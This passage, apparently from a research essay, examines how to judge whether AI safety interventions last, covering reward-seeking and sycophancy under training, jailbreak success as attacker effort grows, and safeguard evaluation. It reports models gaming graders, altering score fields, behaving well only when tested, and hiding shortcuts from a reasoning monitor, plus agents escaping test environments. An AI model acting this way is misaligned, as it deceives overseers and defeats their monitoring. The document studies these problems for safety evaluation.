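| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

A plausible explanation is that training at first favours following the suggestion because a model that can't yet do arithmetic gets only a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, while a suggestion that is right half the time does better. Once the model can calculate, working out the answer does better than following the suggestion, so selection should then favour calculating. Models trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. The sign of s therefore depends on what else the model can do. It also seems to depend on luck, since four of the nine runs with suggestions that were right at least half the time did not produce a sycophantic model.

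In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base over 20 updates on arithmetic word problems. Features that initially accompanied correct answers generally became more active, and those that accompanied wrong answers became less active. Most of the change happened by the third to fifth update, even though the model's accuracy kept improving. Extending a straight line from the first three updates would have greatly overestimated the change.

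The Price estimates matched the measured changes closely, to within 1.6 percentage points for sycophancy. This was expected, because the equation is true by definition and only sampling error could have caused a mismatch. The equation also requires the model from both before and after a training step, so Soubki and colleagues call it a method of accounting, not forecasting. It can show that a trait spread through selection, but it cannot predict how far the trait will spread in the next thousand steps.

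The researchers suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response shows an unwanted trait. In the selection model, this would lower s, and a large enough penalty would make it negative. Safety training before the run lowers only the starting odds. The penalty works only if the grader can recognise the trait, so a dishonest response that looks honest would not be penalised.

### How varied training can overcome a low start

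The Price equation gives the total effect of selection without separating its causes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer who knew this could remove the pressure instead of repeatedly suppressing the trait. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly.

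An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, explains why variety might have this effect. A model can solve a task either with task-specific skills or by reasoning about the grader. Those skills may help little elsewhere, but the habit of reasoning about graders can carry over to every environment with a grader, so each new environment may reinforce the habit in all the others.

In the toy model, the lower the initial probability of reward-seeking, the more environments it needs to prevail. This relationship is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so it is approximately a power law. If the number of environments needed grew as the square root of the reduction, for example, a hundredfold lower initial probability would mean that reward-seeking needed ten times as many environments. A developer could reach that number by expanding its training programme, without rewarding the trait more strongly.

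The result depends on three strong assumptions: that reward-seeking gives an average advantage at the start, that it carries over at least as well as task-specific skills, and that getting better at a task through one does not improve the other. *Physics of RL* proposes testing these assumptions in small models where researchers can set the starting rate and the advantage.

### Training on beneficial behaviour

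In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI changed the rewards directly. They wrote scenarios that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, in 12 fields including medicine and law. They then replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these scenarios and compared the resulting model with a baseline that had received the same amount of ordinary training.

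The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety and benefit to users, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three. A model trained on health scenarios alone improved on 17 of 19 evaluations that had nothing to do with health. It passed up a chance to cheat on impossible coding tasks 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the baseline.

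The benefit came from the reward. When the researchers kept the same scenarios but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly. Some of the gain came from the model refusing more often, as refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But the model also scored higher on questions that both it and the comparison model answered, so refusals don't explain the whole gain.

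These comparisons show better behaviour at the end of a run in which the beneficial rewards never stopped. They can't show whether the improvement would last without those rewards, just as keeping flies on a diet for life can't show whether the benefit would last if the diet ended. A withdrawal test would remove the beneficial scenarios halfway through the run and continue with ordinary training.

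Jagadeesh and colleagues tested persistence in two other ways. They first told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the new model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally well to a prompt that encouraged careful advice. The new model was harder to steer towards harm, but a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so this is not evidence about further training.

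The second test did involve further training. The researchers fine-tuned models (trained them on extra examples) to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far the models' scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison model in this test had not yet had any of the reinforcement learning.

| Evaluation | Fall before reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial training |
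|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The harmful training still taught the model to give bad medical advice, but its behaviour elsewhere worsened much less. This is the study's best evidence of persistence, though it doesn't show that the beneficial rewards caused the persistence. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have the same effect.

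A smaller fall also doesn't prove that the model was changing more slowly. Suppose harmful training multiplies the odds of a bad answer by eight in two models. If the rate of bad answers started at 10% in one and 1% in the other, it would rise to 47% and 7.5%. Their scores would fall by 0.37 and 0.065, much like the general misalignment scores in the table, even though s was the same for both. To tell a lower start from a lower s, researchers would need to measure both models several times during the harmful training and compare how their log odds changed.

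In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiment on open models with their own scenarios. On GPT-OSS-20B, 100 training steps improved behaviour in fields outside the training data and made the model more resistant to harmful prompts. The results on other models were much weaker. They suspect that their scenarios were not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve. The effect therefore appears in more than one model, but its size seems to depend heavily on the model and the data.

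### Models that learn to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tracks an unwanted trait, reward-seeking, across several versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one example, a late version answered 4 when the prompt asked for a random odd number but included a stray note indicating that the grader rewarded even ones.

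Models may distrust a note like that, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning instead. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which graders preferred one style of code and users or developers preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy used the style its documents said graders preferred than the second copy used that same style. Rates of 70% and 30%, for example, would give a gap of 40 percentage points. A model that ignored its grader would have a gap near zero.

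The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. Comparisons between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed closer to zero, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone. In a test where the model had to break a promise to finish its task, the late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

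As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which fits Redwood's view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

These results show a trait growing during training, but they don't show whether safety training would have slowed it, because no version had any. The gap is also hard to convert into odds, so we can't use it to estimate s. The trend may not hold in other models either. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not appear. Olmo may have started with less reward-seeking, received rewards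 that favoured it less, or not trained for long enough.

Reward-seeking also makes it harder to tell whether other safety training has lasted. A model that is honest because it expects graders to reward honesty will pass the same tests as one that is honest regardless of reward. The grader rewards both equally, so further training of this kind won't favour unconditional honesty. As in Geodesic's example of two ways of thinking, the outcome would then depend on which kind of honesty was more common at the start.

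### Shortcuts that become harder to remove

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, suggests that how a model acquired a trait affects the trait's future. In the simple selection model, only the trait's current odds and s should matter. The researchers trained models in four environments with built-in loopholes. Models learned, for instance, to behave safely only when a situation looked like a test, to overstate their confidence that an answer was correct, or to alter an exposed field that held their score. Their ordinary performance sometimes held steady or even improved, so a developer who watched only that performance would have missed the problem.

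Other models could learn these shortcuts by fine-tuning on the responses of a model that already had them. In several cases, a shortcut persisted more strongly when a model had learned it through reinforcement learning than through this kind of fine-tuning. This is direct evidence of persistence, but the trait was harmful and the difference appeared in only some of the cases.

Two models may therefore show the same trait equally often and still respond differently to later training. Similarly, the death rates of the flies moved between warm and cool rooms depended on their past as well as their present temperature. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a few steps of fine-tuning may produce only a shallow pattern of behaviour, while reinforcement learning entrenches it. If that is right, safety training through reinforcement learning could last longer than fine-tuning that produces the same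 test scores. An evaluator would have to train both models further to find out.

### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can remove dangerous material from the data before training begins, instead of teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. Safety training mostly changes how a model behaves, so a model that has learned to refuse questions about making a weapon may still contain the information needed to answer them. Later training then only has to raise the odds that it answers. If the material was removed from the data, later training would first have to teach it to the model.

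The selection model suggests that such a gap in knowledge should survive reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks, because training can't reinforce a dangerous answer that the AI never produces. This protection is weaker if the AI can work out the missing knowledge or look it up with a search tool.

Fine-tuning on the missing material is different, because it supplies the answers directly. The selection model doesn't apply here, because it assumes that training only shifts probability among responses the language model already gives. Soubki and colleagues make the same assumption when they derive the Price equation. Time is then measured by the amount of dangerous material in the later training, and the strength of the protection by how much of that material the language model needs before it becomes dangerous.

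A fair test would train an ordinary model, a filtered one and one with safeguards added afterwards on the same dangerous material, and measure each repeatedly during training. A low score before this training would show only that a model started lower. If the filtered model then improved as fast as the ordinary one, filtering would have only delayed the risk. If it improved more slowly, filtering would have reduced the slope as well.

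Filtering may also fail to lower the initial risk. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied the removal of unwanted examples from fine-tuning data at Google DeepMind. Filtering often worked surprisingly poorly against three traits that a fine-tuned version of Gemini had and other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test.

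In fine-tuning of this kind, a "teacher" model often writes the responses that the new model learns from. For two traits, date confusion and blackmail, Engels and Nanda found small sets of prompts where having a different teacher write the responses removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. The remaining responses from the original teacher apparently still passed it on. Some may have contained versions of the trait too mild for a filter to catch, or the model may have absorbed the trait from a closely related teacher through data that seems unrelated to it.

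These were behavioural traits in fine-tuning data, so the result may not apply to factual knowledge in the much larger pretraining data. Instructions for making a weapon are probably easier to recognise than a faint tendency to blackmail. Even so, a developer can't assume that deleting the obvious examples removes a trait, and should test for it before asking how long the benefit will last.

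## Whether protection holds as attackers try harder

Further training may undo a safeguard by accident, but attackers deliberately look for ways around it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its safety rules. Someone whose first attempt fails can usually try again, so attack effort naturally takes the place of time here, measured in attempts, computing power, hours of expert work or money. The hazard rate μ is then the chance that the next attempt succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed.

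Many published tests measure protection at only one level of attacker effort. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

The lower success rate, 1.4%, is compatible with very different results after 100 attempts. If every attempt has an independent 1.4% chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.986^100, or 76%. If 1.4% of requests always get through and the rest never do, the share that gets through is still 1.4% after each request is tried 100 times.

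A defence that halves the hazard rate of every attempt doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs. That will stop people who give up early, but an attacker with an automated system can try twice as many times. Cem Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that standard safety training moved the intercept of one vulnerability curve but did not prevent failure when attackers put in more effort.

### Why a few attempts can mislead

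Some harmful prompts are much more likely to succeed than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences to predict the results of many attempts from a test with few. Its estimator, SABER, assumes that each prompt has its own fixed chance of success per attempt and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here called a and b.

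The average chance of success on the first attempt is a/(a + b). Among prompts that have failed N times, the average chance on the next attempt is a/(a + b + N). Because of this hidden heterogeneity, the hazard rate falls with effort even though no prompt becomes safer. When N is large, the share of prompts that have never succeeded is roughly

unbroken share = C × N^(−a)

where C depends on a and b. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with a slope of −a. The prompts that resist longest determine the slope, and a short test reveals least about them.

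Two imaginary models show how much this can matter. The table gives the share of prompts that have succeeded at least once.

| Attempts per prompt | Model A (a = 0.2, b = 1.8) | Model B (a = 1, b = 19) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 34% | 34% |
| 100 | 57% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 98% |

Model B looks twice as safe as Model A when attackers get one attempt per prompt, but it is less safe when they get more than about ten. Model A is very weak on some prompts and strong on many others, while Model B is slightly weak on almost all of them.

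In principle, a test with few attempts can therefore rank models wrongly. Feng and colleagues show such a reversal in the ranking of attack methods, but not of models. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but more often by the fifteenth.

Extrapolating from short tests can also understate the total risk if each prompt's chance of success is estimated only from its own record. A prompt that fails all 100 attempts gets an estimated chance of zero. If its true chance is one in 500 per attempt, it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

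SABER avoids this by extending the line from the last measured point, n:

unbroken share after N attempts = unbroken share after n attempts × (n/N)^a

Model B has 16% of its prompts unbroken after 100 attempts. The formula predicts that 1.6% will remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, close to the true value of 1.9%. The simpler method would predict that nearly all of the 16% remain unbroken.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER with 159 harmful prompts, two models, three attack methods and two automated judges. They used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the share of prompts that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the simpler method. The prediction applies only to the prompts and attack method in the test. It also assumes that attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than SABER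 predicts.

### Attack compute against defence compute

Defenders can also increase their effort. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), a FAR.AI study first posted in 2024, examined what happens when attackers and defenders both spend more computing power. It mainly used classifiers, such as spam detectors, because it is easy to tell when an attack has made a classifier give the wrong answer. The main set of models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

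The defence was adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model, train it on the attacked examples and repeat. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size.

For the spam task, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute spent on this training against the compute an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate. Both axes were logarithmic, and the trend for each model size was a straight line:

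ln(attack compute) = c + k × ln(defence compute)

If the slope k is 1, the attacker has to double their compute whenever the defender does to keep the same success rate. If k is below 1, the attacker needs less than double. With a k of 0.5, for example, the defender would have to use 100 times as much compute to make the attacker use ten times as much.

The slope was below 1 at every model size, so attackers gained whenever both sides doubled their compute. Defenders did even worse against kinds of attack not covered in training. However, the slope doesn't show which side uses more compute in total. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker in this experiment had to run a new attack for every input.

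Larger models had a smaller disadvantage. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more resources than defending it. That would improve the intercept, c. But if k stayed below 1, attackers would still gain ground on any given model as both sides used more resources.

Model size alone was not a reliable defence. Without adversarial training, attacks on the spam task succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

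In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the FAR.AI data and found that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as the number of parameters to the power of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much compute for defence. Its original training would take about ten times as much, so defence took a smaller share of total compute in larger models.

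This is encouraging, but it applies to a fixed target and a fixed strength of attack, and attackers' budgets grow too. Canale also proves that predictions based on small models can be too optimistic. If total effort is a sum of several power laws, the fastest-growing one dominates at large sizes, so a curve fitted to small models will underestimate the growth. Canale makes no claim about which trend holds for today's most advanced models.

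Defenders can use compute while a model is answering as well as during training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra compute during answering gives more protection when the underlying model is already robust. An evaluator who tested it only on a model that is not robust might therefore underrate it.

### How the type of attack changes the result

In traditional computer security, a system's work factor is the effort needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models by plotting attack success against the total compute used, so that attacks requiring different amounts of compute can be compared on the same scale.

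Attacks can succeed at similar rates on two models but need very different amounts of compute. Within ten attempts, an attack that uses little compute succeeded on 99% of harmful requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the study and 94% of those to the largest. But reaching a 50% success rate took 2.8 times as much compute on the larger model. With a more compute-intensive attack, it took 20 times as much. Much of that twentyfold increase is probably just the extra compute needed to run a model 14 times as large. Attackers do have to supply that compute, but this doesn't show that the safeguards themselves improved.

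The ranking of two models can also depend on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The extra training lowered the success rate of one attack from 98% to 75% but raised that of another from 36% to 67%.

Feng and colleagues' results show the same problem at 1,000 attempts. By the same judge's ratings, one attack method succeeded on 99% of prompts against Llama-3.1-8B and 72% against GPT-4.1-mini, while another succeeded on 93% and 98%, respectively. Attackers can choose their method, so a defender should plot a separate curve for each method and focus most on the one that takes the least effort to succeed.

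### The gap between attacker and target

More capable attackers achieve more with the same effort. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of language models, one attacking the other. It measured success as the share of 50 harmful requests that got through within 25 attempts, using the best of four attack methods for each pair.

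They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and converted each score into log odds. The capability gap is the attacker's log odds minus the target's. Their median trend is

ln(odds of success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When attacker and target are equally capable, the gap is zero and the formula gives a success rate of 31%. To forecast how well human attackers will do, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that the human score stays at 89.8%. The formula then gives the following success rates.

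| Target's exam score | Predicted success of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

On this forecast, human attackers become less effective as models improve. But attackers can use AI too. If they always have a model as capable as the target, the capability gap stays at zero and their effectiveness doesn't fall. A model already in use faces a growing threat because its attackers can use newer, more capable models, so its hazard rate can rise over calendar time even if neither the model nor its safeguards change.

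The forecast for humans is uncertain. An exam score is a crude measure of skill at getting round safeguards, and the four attack methods don't cover everything a person might try. Four early Llama models were also much more robust than expected from their capability. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the models' safety training was the reason, and later Llama models returned to the general trend.

Data from human attackers suggest otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work developers put into them. The human attackers may still have been more capable than all of the models, in which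 case the predicted decline would not yet have begun. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't credit a model with better protection just because it is more capable.

### Hours and dollars to the first break

The institute also measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. It compared two leading systems released six months apart on requests related to biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as progress "between model generations", but the institute's report does not say that one system was the other's successor.

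The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, though protection had improved unevenly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an institute researcher, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

In July 2026, FAR.AI measured how much money it takes to break the safeguards that stop four leading models from helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. In survival analysis, these last two results are "censored", like the lifespan of an animal that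 is still alive when a study ends, because they give only a minimum cost of breaking the safeguards.

A single time or price also can't show how the hazard rate changes with effort. To measure this, testers would need several teams to attack the same system independently. If the teams take seven hours on average to succeed and the hazard rate is constant, about one in eight should succeed within the first hour, and about one in 17 should still be trying after 20 hours. If the hazard rate rises as teams learn about the system, their times should cluster more closely around seven hours.

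The first break matters so much because a universal jailbreak can be reused. Finding it may take an expert seven hours, but using it again may take only minutes. The developer of a closed system can block the jailbreak once they know about it, but if the model's weights are public, the developer can't fix the copies that other people already have.

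## How an evaluator could assign credit

Suppose a company reports that a new safeguard has halved the number of times its AI agents delete files without permission. An evaluator needs more than that figure to judge whether the benefit will last. The procedure below is new and has not been tested as a whole, but it combines methods that biologists and AI researchers already use for parts of the problem.

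1. Name the failure and the clock before collecting any data.
2. Compare systems with and without the intervention at three or more points along that clock, and record their capability each time.
3. Run the same cases several times in both groups.
4. Withdraw the intervention and keep measuring.
5. Record how severe each failure is.
6. Report a factor, a delay or a changed growth rate, with its margin of error and the period it covers.

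Whether the safeguard appears to work can depend on the choice of clock, such as counting deletions per task or per month. If the safeguard halves deletions per task while the company doubles the number of tasks, users lose as many files each month as before. A company that chooses its clock after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the safeguard look better. The definition of failure matters just as much, because a safeguard that blocks deletions may not reduce the number of attempts.

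Repeated runs show how much the cases differ in difficulty, but they are less informative than new cases. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome on every run, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. If an evaluator runs each case eight times and the outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator needs 4.5 times as many runs (1 + 7 × 0.5) as with a new case each time. Giving both groups the same cases recovers much of this loss, because a hard case then affects both groups.

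The severity of harm can also change the evaluator's verdict. The antibiotic in Zhang and Gems's experiment lengthened the worms' lives by an average of 59%, but in all 12 comparisons the treated worms also spent a larger share of their lives decrepit. Similarly, if a safeguard halves the number of deletions but the average deletion destroys three times as much work, the total loss rises by half.

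### Withdrawing the intervention

AI evaluators have an advantage over biologists because they can copy a system, remove the safeguard from one copy and run both on the same tasks. Doing this in a closed test environment avoids exposing the public to extra risk. They should keep measuring for some time, since the flies that returned to rich food had a very different death rate after two days than after eight.

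The table shows what credit each pattern in the hazard ratio would earn.

| Hazard ratio during use | After withdrawal | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, below one | Returns to one | A constant factor, for the period of use only |
| Steady, below one | Stays where it was | A lasting intercept shift |
| Falls steadily | Stops falling but stays low | A slope change during use and a lasting delay afterwards |
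| Falls steadily | Keeps falling | A lasting slope change |
| Rises towards one | Returns to one | Only the failures already prevented |
| Below one | Rises above one for a time | Failures prevented, minus the extra ones after withdrawal |

Some interventions can't be withdrawn. Nobody can make researchers forget a discovery, and a developer can't put deleted data back into a finished model's original training. The closest substitutes for withdrawal are testing old safety methods on new models and training the finished model on the deleted data.

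### Reporting the result

A good report on the file-deleting agents might read as follows. In 50,000 tasks per group, the safeguard cut deletions from 80 to 40, a factor of 0.50 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.73). If the risk doubles every six months, this is equivalent to a six-month delay (2.7 to 9.3 months). The factor held for a year and returned to one when the evaluators removed the safeguard, so the credit lasts only while the safeguard is in use.

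A report that only says which side of a threshold a result falls on leaves out most of this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. An estimate of about two, with an interval, would have been much more informative.

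### How many failures a comparison needs

When failures are independent, the logarithm of a count of d failures has a variance of about 1/d. Comparing two groups with d failures each gives a variance of 2/d. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The true effect must then be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors from zero. To detect a hazard ratio of r, each group therefore needs

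d = 2 × 2.80² / (ln r)²

If the intervention halves the failure rate, (ln 0.5)² is 0.480, so d, the number of failures needed in each group, is 15.7/0.480, or about 33. The treated group fails half as often, so it needs twice as many tasks to reach 33 failures. If both groups do the same number of tasks, the evaluator needs about 49 failures without the intervention and 25 with it.

A slope change requires four counts, because the evaluator has to measure how fast each group's hazard rate grows. With two measurement windows T months apart, the formula is

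d = 4 × 2.80² / [(β − β′)T]²

Suppose an intervention lengthens the doubling time from six months to eight, and the windows are 12 months apart. Between them, the untreated hazard rate quadruples, while the treated rate rises by a factor of 2.83. The slopes differ by 0.0289 a month, so (β − β′)T is 0.347 and d is 31.4/0.347², or about 261 failures in each of the four counts. The total is about 1,045 failures, 16 times the total for a halved rate.

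Biologists can reach such numbers. Zhang and Gems checked their results with two extra trials that brought each cohort to between 326 and 396 worms, and the fitted parameters barely changed. They also estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, which works directly from the ages at death, because fitting a line to the logarithm of the death rate can give the wrong values. For AI failures, this matters most when failures are rare, because a window with no failures has a rate of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

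A study just large enough to detect a halved rate would usually miss this slope change. With 33 failures in each of the four counts, the chance of detecting it is about 17%. Evaluators who treat "no significant change in slope" as "no change in slope" will therefore give too little credit to interventions that slow the growth of risk, as may have happened with the small groups of mice.

Waiting longer helps more than adding tasks. Spacing the windows 24 months apart instead of 12 reduces the requirement from 261 failures per count to 65. If the counts are equal, a third window halfway between the others doesn't make the slope estimate more precise, but it lets the evaluator check whether the line is straight. The drawback of waiting is that the untreated hazard rate will have grown 16-fold by month 24, and the best evidence for a slope change may arrive too late to inform the decision.

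### Failures too rare to count

Rarer failures require many more tasks. The last column assumes that the windows are 12 months apart and that both groups start at the same failure rate.

| Failure rate at the start | Tasks to detect a halved rate | Tasks to detect a doubling time of 8 months instead of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,800 | 68,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98,000 | 680,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98 million | 680 million |

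A company with millions of users might record enough minor accidents, but nobody can collect data on 33 catastrophes. If no failures occur in n independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so three million tasks without a failure are still compatible with a rate of one in a million. If two groups both have no failures, their data provide no information about the ratio of their failure rates.

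METR (2026) faced this difficulty when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But a few weeks without one are weak evidence about rare events. Even if major incidents averaged 0.75 a week, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in four weeks.

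Tests before release have a different weakness. A model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it would in ordinary use. An intervention could therefore lower the failure rate in tests without changing it in ordinary use. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, and it noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed.

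Evaluators can count minor failures as a substitute for severe ones if both have the same causes. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* provides some evidence that they do. After models were trained to reward hack, or earn a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, on tasks where the harm was minor, they hacked successfully on 78% of tasks where the harm was serious, up from 28%. But the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, and the experiment increased minor failures instead of reducing them. An intervention that reduces minor failures might not reduce severe ones.

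Evaluators can still measure parts of the path to a catastrophe, such as how often a model evades oversight in a test, but they should label what they infer from those measurements about the risk of catastrophe as a judgment.

### A fall that hid a rise

Even a large, statistically clear fall can mislead if the intervention changes what the evaluator can see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

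| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, by frequency of related terms | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An evaluator who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a factor of 0.39, better than halving the failure rate. The solutions themselves suggest a factor of 1.26, which would mean the problem grew. If shortcuts did rise by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

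The 61% is more likely a fall in the telltale words the model used when it mentioned a shortcut than a fall in the number of shortcuts it discussed. If the number of shortcuts discussed had fallen by 61%, the model would have gone from discussing 89 shortcuts out of an initial 100 to discussing 35. Those 35 would be 63.6% of the final total, so the total would have dropped from 100 to about 54. The evidence from the solutions conflicts with such a large improvement. The word-use explanation is an inference, but it shows why evaluators should report the total number of failures alongside the share that a monitor can detect.

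Google also ran a comparison in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Both conclusions come from a small experiment outside any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Evaluators can guard against this mistake by using at least one measure that doesn't depend on the model's description of its own work. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, uses hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and a language model as judge. The file check can catch edits that the agent doesn't mention. In a comparison with human review, the judge was highly effective in clear cases, while the hidden tests added little.

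### Expected effects of seven interventions

The table gives an initial verdict for each kind of intervention. Most are inferred from biology, models or related experiments, because no one has put an AI safety intervention through the whole procedure.

| Intervention | Expected effect | Clock | Evidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filters | Constant factor during use, fading as attackers adapt | Attack effort and calendar time | Inference from the flies' diet. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for every system it tested. | The factor holds against new attacks for a year or more |
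| Safety training | Lower starting odds of bad behaviour, and slower growth if the reward continues | Training steps | Jagadeesh and colleagues found less damage from later harmful training. Slower growth is an inference. | The log odds rise as fast as usual in further training |
| Removal of training data | Intercept shift until the model gets the material elsewhere | Amount of dangerous material in later training | Inference. Engels and Nanda found that filtering often failed to remove behavioural traits. | The model relearns unusually slowly, or a search tool supplies what is missing |
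| Containment fixes | One route to failure disappears | Capability | Inference | More capable models find new routes |
| Pauses | Temporary cut, then an intercept shift from what people learn | Calendar time | Gan's model, not measurements | A rush afterwards brings the hazard rate back to its old curve |
| Continuing safety research | Lower slope while the research continues | Calendar time, checked against capability | Gan's model. Nobody has measured the monthly effect. | Old methods fail on new models |
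| Outside evaluation | No direct effect, but it can prompt or preserve other measures | Calendar time | Inference | Failure rates fall after evaluators report problems, and fall less at similar companies without evaluators |

For safety training, evaluators could also look for the cause of a change. Apollo Research has a method for measuring training pressures, which it has tested on several reinforcement learning pipelines. If the pressure towards an unwanted trait remains after an intervention, the trait is more likely to return.

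A containment fix can steepen the slope even as it reduces risk. Suppose agents escape from a test environment by two routes. The first has a constant hazard rate of 0.8% a month. The second starts at 0.2% a month and doubles every six months as models improve. A fix closes the first route completely.

| Month | Hazard rate without the fix | Hazard rate with the fix | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
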